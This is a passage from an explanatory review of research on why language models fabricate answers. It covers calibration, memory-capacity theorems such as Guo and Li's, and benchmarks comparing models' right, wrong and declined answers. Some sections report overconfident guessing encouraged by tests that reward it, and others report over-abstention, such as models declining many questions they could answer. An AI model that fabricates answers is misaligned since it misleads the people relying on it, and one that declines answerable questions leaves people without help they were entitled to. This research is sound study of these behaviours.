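The bound for birthdays assumes that each fact can be stated in only one way. Kalai and colleagues expect more hallucination when there are several ways, though they don't prove it. Varied wording also makes the singleton rate hard to count. If five web pages give the same birthday in different words, a program that compares sentences will count five singletons, even though the pages all state one fact. Uzunoglu and colleagues faced a similar problem in a second task, which used DNA sequences of 200 bases. They counted a sequence as a singleton if no other training sequence overlapped with it by more than 150 bases. A cut-off of 100 or 180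 would have given a different singleton rate for the same data.

Kalai and colleagues point out that falsehoods in the training text can only add to a base model's errors, so the lower bound still holds. But the error rate may then be well above the bound for reasons unrelated to singletons. Post-training removes some of these inherited errors, such as common misconceptions.

The reply is weakest on the assumption that users ask the same questions that appear in the training text, and equally often. Kalai and colleagues admit that this is unrealistic and expect more errors when it doesn't hold. For example, asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier may confuse a model because the question is rare in ordinary text. But users' questions can also be easier than those in the training text. A model with a singleton rate of 20% could make almost no errors if its users asked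 only about national capitals. The bound is a minimum for questions drawn from the training distribution, and particular groups of users may see far fewer errors.

The theorem also assumes that facts carry no information about each other. Birthdays come close to this, but chemical formulas don't, because a chemist can often guess an unknown compound from related ones. Uzunoglu and colleagues add a "frontier" of plausible but unproven statements to the theory. If a model's guesses on the frontier are true with an average probability of γ, it makes

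γ/(1 − γ)

discoveries for every hallucination there. At γ = 0.5 this is one discovery per hallucination, and at γ = 0.9 it is nine. Structure in the data can therefore greatly reduce the share of new claims that are false, but some will be false as long as the model is guessing. For facts without such structure, the original bound is unaffected.

### Calibration before and after post-training

The best-known evidence on calibration is a pair of GPT-4 charts OpenAI published in 2023. They group the model's answers to multiple-choice questions by the probability it gave them, and show how often the answers in each group were right. The probabilities matched the actual accuracy less closely after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards preferred answers. Kalai and colleagues take this as evidence that base models are often calibrated, while post-trained ones may not be.

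The theorem needs a different kind of calibration from calibration over lettered options. Kalai and colleagues write only that pretrained models satisfy "related forms" of calibration, and they rely on their argument that pretraining should produce the form the theorem needs.

In newer measurements of post-trained models, Kalai and colleagues gave the SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and stated in each question how the answers would be scored. When the scoring was equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9 points for a wrong answer, all four models scored below zero on average, so they would have done better by declining every question. This overconfidence is a failure of behavioural calibration and does not show how far the models' text calibration had drifted.

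Fine-tuning for too long can also damage calibration. Uzunoglu and colleagues compared how often gpt-oss-20b repeated an answer in 16 attempts with how often that answer was right. After one pass through the fine-tuning data, the mismatch was about the same at every singleton rate. After three or five passes, it grew with the singleton rate, and extra singletons no longer led to more discoveries.

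None of these newer experiments compares a recent base model with its own post-trained version, so the case that current base models meet the theorem's condition rests on theory and older, indirect measurements. The evidence suggests that assistants are miscalibrated, so the theorem doesn't imply that they must fabricate. When they do fabricate, there must be another cause, such as training or tests that reward guessing.

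### Why do models invent references?

The singleton bound does not predict that models will invent references, because the training text usually mentions a publication several times. Yet when Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, the chatbots gave three different wrong titles, dated 2002, 2005 and 2007. The correct year was 2001.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a model can make more errors than the minimum. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause is the network itself, which stores titles less reliably than a database would. The storage experiments support this. Lu and colleagues' models memorised almost nothing exactly unless they had seen it at least about 35 times. A network may therefore be unable to give the title of a paper that its training text mentions ten times, even though that paper isn't a singleton.

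Missing data may also contribute. People who ask for a reference usually want one that supports a particular claim, as when a lawyer wants a case that supports an argument. The training text may mention every relevant case a hundred times but connect it to that argument only once, or never. If no such case exists, any case the model names will be wrong. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to count how often the training text mentions the works that a model gets wrong, and how often it makes the connection that the user asked about.

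### Innovation

Das and Srivastava show that even if calibration leads to hallucination, being miscalibrated isn't enough to avoid it. They say that a model "innovates" if it gives any probability to statements that are absent from its training data. A model that hallucinates must innovate, because the theory assumes that everything in the training data is true. They prove that a model that innovates almost always hallucinates too, provided that true statements are rare and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true.

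They also bound the rate. If g(U) is the share of the model's output that is new, K the largest possible number of true statements and |U| the number of unseen ones, then with a probability of at least 1 − ε,

hallucination rate ≥ g(U) × [1 − K/(ε|U|)].

If 20% of a model's output is new and there are a million unseen statements for every true one, then with 99% probability at least 19.998% of the output is false. The formula doesn't include calibration, so a miscalibrated model avoids hallucination only if it also stops making new claims. A model can abstain without making a new claim if "I don't know" occurs in the training data.

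The innovation rate is also easier to measure than miscalibration, because a developer only has to check which outputs are missing from the training data. But the result is weaker when Das and Srivastava restate it in terms of missing mass, which they divide by K + 1. With a million true statements and a missing mass of 20%, a calibrated model's guaranteed minimum hallucination rate would be at most 0.00002%. Kalai and Vempala's bound is far stronger when its extra assumption holds, which is that all unseen statements have the same expected frequency.

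One can object that the result assumes its conclusion, because if nearly every new statement is false, "new" and "false" mean almost the same thing. A model that works out that 572 is less than 120,523 without having seen the two numbers together is innovating without hallucinating. Das and Srivastava claim the equivalence only within Kalai and Vempala's framework, but they also tested a case outside it. They trained models that predict each word from the previous one to six words on 2,350 customer reviews. A human and four language models judged whether each generated text could be a review, and the share of texts that failed closely followed the share that were new. The judges assessed only whether a text could be a review, so a fluent review full of false claims would pass. Das and Srivastava leave open whether the relationship holds for modern language models.

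### Proofs that no model is always right

Other proofs conclude, without reference to training data, that hallucination is inevitable. The best known, in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024), uses the theory of computation. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) restates two arguments of this kind.

The first argument makes one numbered list of all possible models and another of all possible questions. It then defines the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's, and so on, so every model is wrong at least once. Adding a model that checks another model's answers doesn't help, because the combination is also on the list. But the argument defines the correct answers specifically so that the models get them wrong, and it guarantees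 only one error for each model.

The second argument concerns a real problem, which users raise when, for instance, they ask whether a loop in their code will end. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. A language model that always answers yes or no to this question must therefore make infinitely many errors. If it made only finitely many, a programmer could add a table of corrections and get the program that Turing proved impossible. But the proof requires the model to answer every time. A model that sometimes refuses is incomplete, as Mohsin and colleagues say, but it need not state anything false.

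Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) reply in their title that hallucinations are inevitable but "can be made statistically negligible". An infinite number of errors can be harmless if the questions are rare enough. Suppose users ask question 1 half of the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, and each further question half as often as the one before. A model that is wrong on every question after the thirtieth makes infinitely many errors, but users see one only about once in a billion questions. This reply doesn't affect the singleton bound, which already weights each question by how often it comes up.

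A third line of research studies what a program can learn about a language, meaning a set of valid strings, from examples alone. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, proved that a program can eventually produce only new, valid strings, even when it can never work out which language the examples come from. This does not contradict the result on innovation, because the assumptions differ. Das and Srivastava assume that nothing distinguishes one unseen statement from another, whereas a language has structure that a program can use to find valid unseen strings.

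Avoiding errors, however, can mean leaving out valid strings. Suppose the valid strings are the multiples of an unknown number, and the examples so far are 12, 24 and 60. The unknown number could be 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 or 12. A program that produces only multiples of 12 will never make an error, but if the number is 2, it leaves out five sixths of the valid strings. A program that produces all even numbers covers more, but makes errors if the number is 4. More examples would settle this case. But according to Kalai and colleagues, work by Kleinberg and Mullainathan and by Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2025) shows that the conflict remains for broad classes of languages, where any model that goes beyond its training data will either produce invalid strings or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

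A question-answering model can fail to produce the full range by declining some questions. The results therefore allow a model that never states a falsehood, as long as its users accept that it will not answer every question.

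## Does limited memory cause fabrication even when the model may abstain?

A model also needs memory to abstain correctly, because it must distinguish the claims it has learned from all others. Guo and Li (2026) calculated how much memory this takes in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*. They assume that the training data contain every fact, so the singleton bound does not apply, and that the model may reject any claim. Even then, a model with too little memory accepts some falsehoods unless it rejects many of the facts.

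### A compact memory of a list

The theory builds on membership testing, a computer science problem in which a program stores a list and later must determine whether a given item is on it. A web browser, for example, may check every address against a list of malicious sites. The full list takes a lot of space, so programmers often use a Bloom filter, which Burton Bloom invented in 1970.

A Bloom filter is a row of bits that all start at 0. To add an item, the program sets a few of these bits to 1. A fixed formula, called a hash function, calculates their positions from the item in a way that looks random. Suppose the program adds Ada, whose positions are 3 and 11, and Ben, whose positions are 7 and 11. To look up a name, the program calculates its positions and accepts the name if all the bits there are 1. It always accepts Ada and Ben. But if Cleo's positions are 3 and 7, it accepts her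 too, though she was never added, because adding Ada set bit 3 and adding Ben set bit 7.

A Bloom filter therefore never rejects an item on the list, but it accepts some items that aren't on it. Its error rate depends on the number of bits per item, not on the length of the items. To accept only 1% of items not on the list, a Bloom filter needs about 9.6 bits per listed item, while the best possible design needs log2 100, or about 6.6. It is impossible to tell from the bits alone which accepted items are errors.

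### How much memory a fact needs

Guo and Li treat a language model as a membership tester for a vast set of plausible claims, such as every combination of a name and a birthday. A small random subset of these claims are facts, and the rest count as false. The model is trained on all the facts, then gives each claim a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be a fact. Its memory budget is the amount of information its parameters contain about which claims are facts. This is usually far less than the model's total capacity.

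Let P be the distribution of scores that the model gives to facts, and Q the distribution of scores that it gives to non-facts. The KL divergence, named after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler, measures how much P differs from Q:

KL(P‖Q) = sum over all scores x of P(x) × log2 [P(x)/Q(x)].

Guo and Li's theorem applies to a long list of facts drawn from a much larger universe. For given limits on the average error for facts and for non-facts, the memory needed per fact is the smallest KL(P‖Q) among distributions P and Q that stay within those limits.

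If facts and non-facts receive each score at the same rate, every ratio is 1, every logarithm is 0, and the model needs no memory. If every fact scores 1 and so do 10% of non-facts, only the score of 1 contributes to the divergence, because facts never receive any other score. The divergence is then log2(1/0.1), or about 3.3 bits.

A thought experiment shows why 3.3 bits per fact are enough. A long, numbered list of random rules is fixed before anyone knows the facts, and each rule accepts any given claim with a probability of 10%. A rule accepts all n facts with a probability of 0.1^n, so the first rule that does is typically around number 10^n in the list. That number has about n digits, and each digit takes 3.3 bits to store. A program that stores only this number accepts every fact, along with about 10% of all other claims. Guo and Li use a similar construction to show that a program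 can reach the minimum, though theirs would be too slow for practical use.

Fewer bits would not be enough. The memory narrows the possibilities for each fact from the whole universe of claims to the tenth that the program accepts, which takes log2 10 bits per fact.

### One score for facts and some falsehoods

The best way to use a limited memory depends on how training penalises errors. Guo and Li first consider log loss, the same kind of penalty that pretraining uses. A score of x costs −ln x if the claim is a fact and −ln(1 − x) if it isn't. For this penalty, they prove that exactly one pair of distributions is optimal. Every fact receives the same high score x*. A fraction q* of the non-facts receives x* too, and all other non-facts receive 0. The divergence is then log2 (1/q*), so

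q* = 2^(−bits per fact).

When memory is limited, the model with the lowest loss gives a non-fact a score above 0 only if it can't distinguish it from a fact. A separate, middling score for doubtful claims would add unnecessary loss. If some non-facts had a score of 0.3 and no fact did, that score would identify them as false, so the model could lower it to 0 and reduce its loss without using any more memory. The model also can't reduce its loss by forgetting some facts completely, because the loss on a fact grows without limit as its score approaches 0.

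The value of x* also depends on how heavily the loss counts facts. If facts as a group count λ times as much as non-facts as a group, total loss for a given q* is lowest at x* = λ/(λ + q*). The last column of the table shows x* for λ = 1.

| Bits per fact | Non-facts that score the same as facts (q*) | Their score if both groups count equally |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.67 |
| 3.3 | 10% | 0.91 |
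| 10 | 0.1% | 0.999 |

A developer can't remove these errors by having the model state only claims that score above some threshold. With 3.3 bits per fact, any threshold up to 0.91 lets through all the facts and a tenth of the non-facts, and any higher threshold lets through nothing.

The fraction q* falls exponentially as memory grows. At the ceiling of 2 bits per parameter, a model with 1 billion parameters can store 2 billion bits. If it used all of them to store 600 million claims, it would have 3.3 bits for each claim and would accept 10% of falsehoods. Storing the same number of claims, a model with 500 million parameters would accept about 31%, and one with 3 billion would accept 0.1%.

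Memory determines q* but not x*, the model's confidence in these falsehoods. Weighting both groups equally suits a test in which half of the claims are facts. Suppose instead that there are 999 falsehoods for every fact and that each claim counts the same, so that λ is 1/999. With 3.3 bits per fact, the model still gives the same score to all the facts and a tenth of the falsehoods. These claims now include about 100 falsehoods for every fact, so the best score for them is about 0.01. A model that states only claims it scores at 0.5 or higher would therefore state none. The lack of memory prevents the model from telling these falsehoods from facts, but its training determines whether it fabricates or abstains.

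Xu and colleagues prove a related guarantee for any model with calibrated confidence. At least 90% of the claims it scores at 0.9 or above are true, though few facts may score that high.

### Forgetting facts to accept fewer falsehoods

In practice, a model must either state a claim or not. Guo and Li call the share of facts that the model rejects ε_K and the share of non-facts that it accepts ε_N. If Bern(p) stands for a decision that comes out as "yes" with probability p, the minimum memory per fact is

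KL(Bern(1 − ε_K) ‖ Bern(ε_N)) = (1 − ε_K) log2 [(1 − ε_K)/ε_N] + ε_K log2 [ε_K/(1 − ε_N)].

For a model that forgets half of its facts and accepts 1% of falsehoods, this is

0.5 × log2 (0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × log2 (0.5/0.99) = 2.82 − 0.49 = 2.33 bits.

With the same 2.33 bits per fact, a model that forgets nothing accepts 2^(−2.33), or about 20%, of falsehoods. The table gives other combinations for this budget and for one twice as large.

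| Facts accepted | Falsehoods accepted with 2.33 bits per fact | Falsehoods accepted with 4.66 bits per fact |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 4% |
| 90% | 12% | 1.9% |
| 75% | 5.6% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 1% | 0.04% |
| 25% | 0.02% | under 0.0001% |

A low rate of fabrication therefore requires either more memory or less coverage. By rejecting about 30% of the facts, a model with 2.33 bits per fact can reduce its false acceptances to about 4%, the same rate as a model that has twice the memory and forgets nothing.

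Rejecting claims after training is a poor substitute for using memory differently from the start. Suppose a model has reached the optimum for log loss with 2.33 bits per fact, so it accepts all facts and 20% of falsehoods. The accepted claims all have the same score, so the developer can only make the model decline some of them at random. Declining half leaves 50% of the facts and 10% of the falsehoods, although the same amount of memory would allow the model to accept as many facts and only 1% of the falsehoods.

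In the thought experiment with random rules, this means searching for a rule that accepts only 1% of all claims but half of the facts. Such rules are about as rare as rules that accept 20% of all claims and every fact, so writing down their position in the series takes the same number of bits. The rule can accept whichever half of the facts is easiest. If a developer instead decides beforehand which half to drop, each remaining fact gets 4.66 bits, and the model accepts 4% of falsehoods. Real networks mostly lose the rarest facts, so they have little freedom in which facts to drop, and 4% is probably more realistic for them.

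As the share of accepted falsehoods approaches zero, the memory requirement grows without limit, unless the model rejects every fact. A Bloom filter never rejects an item on its list, but it also accepts some items that aren't on it. Guo and Li point out that a filter that may reject listed items but never accepts an unlisted one can't exist in this setting.

The infinite memory requirement, however, comes from assuming an unlimited universe. In a finite universe, a model could store the complete list. A list of 10,000 numbers with 13 digits each takes about 31 bits per number, and a birthday takes only 8.5 bits if the program is already given the list of people it will be asked about. Avoiding all fabrication therefore takes a finite amount of memory, but that amount can be many times what a model has available.

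### Random strings and ISBNs

In the first of two experiments, Guo and Li trained two-layer transformers with 8,767, 15,145 and 33,085 parameters to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters, which served as facts. Each of the 30,000 training rounds used all of the facts and an equal number of new random strings as non-facts. The loss weighted facts between a quarter and eight times as heavily as non-facts.

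Most non-facts ended up with scores near 0, but some scored as high as the facts. This pattern matches the theory and was clearest when the facts' scores were close together. When the loss gave facts little weight, the scores of both groups spread out, which Guo and Li attribute to the network's design.

They then calculated the KL divergence between the two groups' scores and compared it with the theoretical minimum for the losses the networks had reached. The networks' divergence was about 12% above this minimum. No model can go below it, so the interesting result is how close they came. The networks also stored close to 2 bits per parameter, as in the experiments with biographies. In one run with equal weights, the minimum was 1.61 bits per fact, which corresponds to accepting about a third of all random strings.

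When the loss weighted facts more heavily, the networks rejected fewer facts, but they accepted many more non-facts and stored less information per fact. Guo and Li therefore recommend that training put more emphasis on rejecting non-facts.

The theorem assumes that facts are a tiny share of all claims. To test how much this matters, Guo and Li shrank the universe until facts made up 0.3%, 3% and 30% of it. With equal weights, the networks were 12%, 12% and 40% above the minimum, so the formula remains a good approximation until facts become common. (The paper also gives 0.3% as the share in the main experiment, but 15,145 out of 26^15 strings is smaller by about fourteen orders of magnitude.)

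In the second experiment, Guo and Li left the 2 billion parameters of the pretrained model Qwen3.5-2B unchanged and trained adapters with 104,448 or 208,896 parameters to recognise 10,000 facts. The facts were either random 13-digit IDs or real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. In all twelve runs, the divergence was 14–22% above the minimum.

The larger adapter stored only 0.17 bits per trained parameter, or about 3.6 bits per fact, and the smaller stored 0.27 bits per parameter, or about 2.8 per fact. An ideal model with the larger adapter's losses would accept roughly one in eight falsehoods, and one with the smaller adapter's losses would accept one in five. Guo and Li attribute the low figures to the limited ways an adapter can change a model. Training was also much shorter, as the model saw each fact only 80 times.

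The ISBN runs came as close to the minimum as the runs with random IDs. Guo and Li conclude that pretraining speeds up learning but doesn't noticeably change the trade-off between memory and errors. However, each false ISBN had the first four digits of a real one, eight random digits and a correct check digit, so knowing how ISBNs are built didn't help in spotting the false ones. The runs therefore show that the theory holds for real facts when patterns can't help, but they don't test cases where patterns could.

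In both experiments, the models learned to score claims that the researchers supplied and never had to write an answer or say "I don't know". Guo and Li cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues, with 400,000 invented profiles, as evidence about text that models write themselves. On people who appeared only four times in training, a model with 253 million parameters was about 40% accurate, while one with 7.2 million hallucinated almost everything. This shows that small models fabricate when they complete text, but not whether they would still do so after training that rewards them for declining to answer.

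### Memory for rules

Xu and colleagues extend the theory to models that must also use memory for rules. Anxin Guo is an author of both papers, so the second is not an independent check of the first.

They start by deriving the trade-off in another way, from the information contained in the scores instead of the parameters. If the scores contain R nats per fact (a nat is about 1.44 bits) and the model accepts a share α of the facts, then the share of falsehoods that it accepts is at least

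exp[−(R + h(α))/α], where h(α) = −α ln α − (1 − α) ln(1 − α).

With 2.33 bits, or 1.61 nats, and half of the facts accepted, this gives 1%, the same as Guo and Li's formula.

Xu and colleagues then divide everything that a model retains from its training data into three parts. One is information about the rules, and another is information about arbitrary facts. The third, which they call excess memorisation, is a record of which true statements happened to be in the training data. It doesn't help the model tell true from false. For a model that accepts all n arbitrary facts, they prove that

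share of falsehoods accepted ≥ 2^[−(C − C_rule − C_gen)/n].

Here C is the total budget in bits, and C_rule is the minimum the model must use for the rules. C_gen is the minimum it must have used for excess memorisation, as calculated from the gap between its performance on training examples and on new ones.

Suppose a model has 10 million bits and a million arbitrary facts to store. If it used all of the bits for the facts, it would have 10 bits for each and could accept as few as 0.1% of falsehoods about them. If rules take up 5 million bits and excess memorisation another 1.7 million, 3.3 bits per fact remain, and the model must accept at least 10% of these falsehoods, even if it applies its rules correctly to new cases.

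In their experiments, networks that had to learn more rules generally made more errors on arbitrary facts, which is consistent with this explanation. In another set of runs, Xu and colleagues kept the arbitrary facts fixed and raised the share of rule-based facts in the training data from 25% to 95%. Small and medium-sized networks generally made few errors only when the share was between these extremes, while the share mattered less for larger networks.

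A deliberately simple model illustrates why the mix of facts can matter. It has one adjustable number, its centre, and accepts everything within a certain distance of it. Arbitrary facts are scattered around one point and rule-based facts around another. Training on more facts of one kind moves the centre towards them, so the model can accept most of the other kind only by widening its range, which makes it accept more falsehoods too. A centre between the two points needs a narrower range, but even at the best position the model accepts some falsehoods.

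The way Xu and colleagues count errors makes the experiments harder to interpret. The threshold for counting a false completion as an error is the probability of the network's least probable true fact, which may be a rule-based fact that never appeared in the training data. A single failed inference can therefore lower the threshold for all arbitrary facts, even if the network remembers them well. Some of the errors that appear with more rules may come from failed inferences rather than a lack of memory for arbitrary facts. Xu and colleagues didn't measure the networks' memory directly, and they describe the evidence as qualitative.

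### Abstaining on unfamiliar names

The rules in that work help a model derive facts. A rule such as "decline questions about people you have never heard of" could also help it abstain. Guo and Li exclude such rules by assuming that nothing about a claim indicates whether it is true. In their proofs, they can shuffle all the claims in the universe without changing the average error. This works for random facts, but shuffling real claims would destroy patterns that a model could use.

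Real facts come in clusters, with many facts about the same person, place or book. To see how much this matters, suppose a program stores only birthdays. It can store them in little more than 8.5 bits per person if it leaves out the names. It then returns the right date for everyone whose birthday it stored, but fabricates an arbitrary date for anyone else.

Adding a filter for names can make the program abstain on 99% of strangers, but the filter takes at least another 6.6 bits per person. The theorem requires the same total of about 15 bits, because a program that gives one date for 1% of strangers accepts one in 36,500 of the possible claims about them, and log2 36,500 is about 15.

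If the program stores only birthdays, learning when to abstain nearly doubles the memory it needs. But it needs only one filter entry per person, however many facts it stores about them. In Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, each person's attributes take about 47.6 bits, so the filter would increase memory use by only 14%. With a fixed amount of memory, the program would have room for about 12% fewer people, but it would fabricate answers about 1% of strangers instead of all of them.

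A model may recognise a name without knowing the answer to the question. It may have learned the titles of a novelist's books but not her birthday, and if it answers whenever it recognises a name, it will make up a date. To avoid this, it could record which of the six attributes it has stored for each person. That takes at most 6 more bits per person, so abstention would still need fairly little memory. These figures are for a well-designed program. Whether a network learns anything similar depends on how developers train it to abstain.

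Name recognition does little to help when every part of a false claim is familiar. An invented reference may combine a real author, a real journal and a plausible title, and an invented court case may pair two common surnames with a real court. To reject these, a model must have stored which combinations exist. Guo and Li name legal cases and bibliographic entries as typical of the facts for which models have very little memory, and their theorem describes such facts much better than it describes biographies.

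Even here, a model can decline the whole category. Refusing every request for an ISBN takes almost no memory and prevents every invented ISBN. The model also withholds the ISBNs it knows, but a small model that has stored hardly any of them loses few correct answers.

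## Do smaller models fabricate more, or only know less?

One model can state more falsehoods than another because it knows less, or because it guesses more readily when it doesn't know. The two causes multiply:

errors per question = share of questions missed × errors per miss.

Size clearly affects the share of misses (questions answered falsely or declined), but its effect on errors per miss is much less certain.

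A small model can fabricate more answers than a large one just because it knows less. Suppose two models face the same 1,000 questions, and the large model knows 600 of the answers while the small one knows 200. Both always answer when they know, and both decline 60% of the questions they can't answer.

| | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 600 | 200 |
| Wrong | 160 | 320 |
| Declined | 240 | 480 |
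| Errors per question | 16% | 32% |
| Errors per attempt | 21% | 62% |
| Errors per miss | 40% | 40% |

The small model states twice as many falsehoods as the larger one, and its answers are wrong about three times as often, although it is no more likely to guess when it doesn't know an answer. To match the larger model's 160 falsehoods, it would have to decline 80% of the questions it can't answer.

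### Accuracy against size

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* credits Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer with showing in 2020 that a model's size determines how much knowledge fits into its parameters. Kandpal and colleagues later found that, within the BLOOM family of open models, accuracy on rare facts rises almost linearly with the logarithm of model size.

Bojie Li released *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* in April 2026 and revised it that summer. The test has 1,400 questions, mostly from Wikidata, GPT-5 and records of computer scientists. Li left out questions that a model could answer by calculation or by rule.

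Six reference models determine how obscure each question is. Five have known sizes (0.5 billion, 7.6 billion, 32 billion, 235 billion and 1 trillion parameters), and the sixth is Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each question goes into the tier of the weakest model that answers it correctly, or into a seventh tier if none can. If a weaker model was right where a stronger one was wrong, Li dropped the question as probably ambiguous. Each tier has 200 questions. The first tier includes a question about the capital of Norway, the third one about the year of the Battle of Hastings, and the fifth one about the founding year of Eliot, a town in Maine. The seventh includes a question about which country Tadekho Hill is in (Canada).

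After removing 89 more faulty questions, Li tested 93 open models from 19 developers, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Averaged over the seven tiers, their accuracy followed the line

accuracy = 24.2% + 15.9% × log10 (parameters in billions).

The line gives an accuracy of 24% for a model with 1 billion parameters, 40% for 10 billion, 56% for 100 billion and 72% for a trillion. Size accounts for 91% of the variance in accuracy. Estimates of a model's size from its accuracy, using the same line, are typically off by a factor of about 1.5, and a 90% prediction interval extends to a factor of 3.2 in each direction.

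Scores also rise with size within single families, where the training is more alike. Google's Gemma 3 models scored 14% with 270 million parameters, 20% with 1 billion, 33% with 4 billion, 40% with 12 billion and 46.5% with 27 billion. Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models rose from 24% with 1 billion to 52% with 70 billion.

The slope of the line is less informative than it seems, because the tiers nearly fix it in advance. Four of the seven tiers become answerable between the smallest reference model and the one with a trillion parameters, a gain of 57 points for a 2,000-fold increase in size, or about 17 points for each tenfold increase. Models from many other developers also fall close to this line, which the design didn't guarantee. The logarithmic trend is also compatible with storage that grows in proportion to size, since each further tier represents a much larger number of rarer facts.

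Newer models don't appear to store more facts per parameter than older ones. Li added release dates to the fit for 100 open models that came out between September 2023 and June 2026. At a given size, accuracy rose by 0.13 points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33. If capability per parameter doubled about every three and a half months, as the "Densing Law" states, accuracy would have risen by 1.29 points a month. On GPQA Diamond, a science test that depends heavily on reasoning, models of the same size did improve by about 2 points a month.

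Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), two writers on the forum LessWrong, reanalysed the April version in *Sanity-checking incompressible knowledge probes*. They found a scoring rule that contradicted the paper's description and flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong. The finding about newer models held in every check they made, including one that gave each developer its own baseline. However, the interval in the revised paper includes gains of up to 4 points a year, equivalent to having about 1.8 times as many parameters.

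Accuracy depends on how often a model answers as well as on what it knows, because a model gets no credit for questions it declines. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73% and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, only 51%. On the fifth tier, the older model declined 15% of the questions and the newer one 85%, so much of the apparent loss of knowledge may be caution. Guessing can also raise a score. SmolLM2, a model with 362 million parameters, scored 18% on the hardest tier, against 10% for Claude Opus 4.6, though it is very unlikely to know more. Many of these questions ask for a researcher's field, and naming the right field earns half a point even if the answer shows no knowledge of the person.

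### False answers against size

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* does not give a line relating wrong answers to model size, but the published fits imply one. Li repeated the analysis with a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, so the score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. With no floor on the tier scores, this score rises by 29.5 points for each tenfold increase in size. Right answers account for 15.9 of those points, so the share of wrong answers must fall by 13.6 points. The published results for Gemini 3.1 Pro then fix the height of the line.

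| Parameters | Right | Wrong | Rest, mostly declined | Errors per miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 24% | 52% | 24% | 68% |
| 10 billion | 40% | 38% | 22% | 63% |
| 100 billion | 56% | 24% | 20% | 55% |
| 1 trillion | 72% | 11% | 17% | 38% |

On average, small open models guess more often when they don't know the answer. Sturb and LawrenceC noticed the same tendency in the April data. But most of the decline in falsehoods from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters comes from larger models knowing more. Misses fall from 76% to 44% of all questions over this range, while the share of misses that are errors falls by only 13 points.

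Individual models also fall further from this line than from the line for accuracy. As Li raised the penalty for a wrong answer from zero to one point and then to two, the share of variance that model size explains fell from 91% to 83% and then to 72%.

Part of the remaining slope may come from which questions each model misses. A small model misses questions from almost every tier, while a very large one misses mainly the most obscure. Questions about researchers, which end by inviting the model to say so if it doesn't know the person, make up 43% of the three hardest tiers but only 11% of the four easier ones. These questions are therefore a larger share of what large models miss, which would lower large models' errors per miss even if they were just as likely as small models to guess on the same question.

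The rate of wrong answers also depends on the type of fact. Models gave wrong answers to up to 47% of questions about founding years but less than 1% of questions about capitals, perhaps because any four-digit number makes a plausible year.

### One developer, different sizes

Comparing models from the same developer holds at least some of the training data and post-training constant. The table gives approximate results from the 2026 tests on the three hardest tiers of *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*. The larger model in each pair comes first, judging by product names, since neither OpenAI nor Google has disclosed the sizes.

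| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Errors per miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 50% | 49% | 1% | 98–99% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 32% | 67% | 1% | 98–99% |
| GPT-5 mini | 12% | 3% | 85% | 3–4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 2% | 3% | 94% | 3–4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking | 53% | 45% | 1% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 38% | 48% | 14% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67% | 9% | 24% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 50% | 44% | 6% | 89% |

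When the two GPT-4.1 models failed to answer a question correctly, they had almost always guessed wrong rather than declined to answer, while the two small GPT-5 models almost never guessed. Model size made no visible difference within either pair. Between the two mini models, OpenAI's new training recipe cut the share of misses that were wrong guesses by about 95 percentage points.

In Google's 2.5 generation, the smaller model guessed less than the larger one, but in the 3.1 generation it guessed far more. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy is inflated because it was one of the reference models, but that doesn't explain why it declined to answer so many of the questions it didn't get right.

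The OpenAI rates come from the paper's discussion of developers, and the Google rates come from its table of wrong answers. The two sources can differ widely for the same model. The discussion gives Gemini 3 Flash a rate of 35%, but the table implies about 96%. The contrast between the OpenAI models doesn't depend on resolving this discrepancy. GPT-4.1 answered half of the questions correctly, so its 98% rate must be a share of the questions it missed, and the GPT-5 models' 3–4% is very low whichever denominator Li used.

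Anthropic's models give another example. In the first round of AA-Omniscience, in November 2025, Jackson and colleagues report that the smaller model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, was right on 16% of the questions and had 26 errors per 100 misses. It was therefore wrong on about 22% of all questions and declined, or was only partly right, on the other 62%. The larger Claude 4.1 Opus was right on 36%. Its score of 4.8, which is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, implies that it was wrong on about 31% and declined or was partly right on 33%, or 49 errors per 100 misses. Haiku had less than half as many right answers as Opus, but it also had fewer wrong answers, both in total and per miss. The two models belong to different generations, so the difference can't be attributed to size alone.

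Across all the open models they tested, Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy clearly rose with the number of parameters, but that larger models did not consistently make fewer errors per miss.

### Similar size, different developers

*Know2Guess* (June 2026) is a benchmark that separates questions a model should answer from questions on which it should abstain. Although both have 8 billion parameters, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B abstained on all of the questions that called for abstention, while Meta's Llama-3-8B abstained on 11%. On the questions that called for an answer, Llama got 41% right and Qwen about 34%.

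Qwen's caution also led it to decline 36% of the questions it was supposed to answer. The table compares it with three other models. Wrong answers are what remains after subtracting right answers and abstentions, and Qwen3-8B's accuracy is calculated from its overall score.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Errors per miss | Declined when it should |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28% | 39% | 33% | 55% | 81% |
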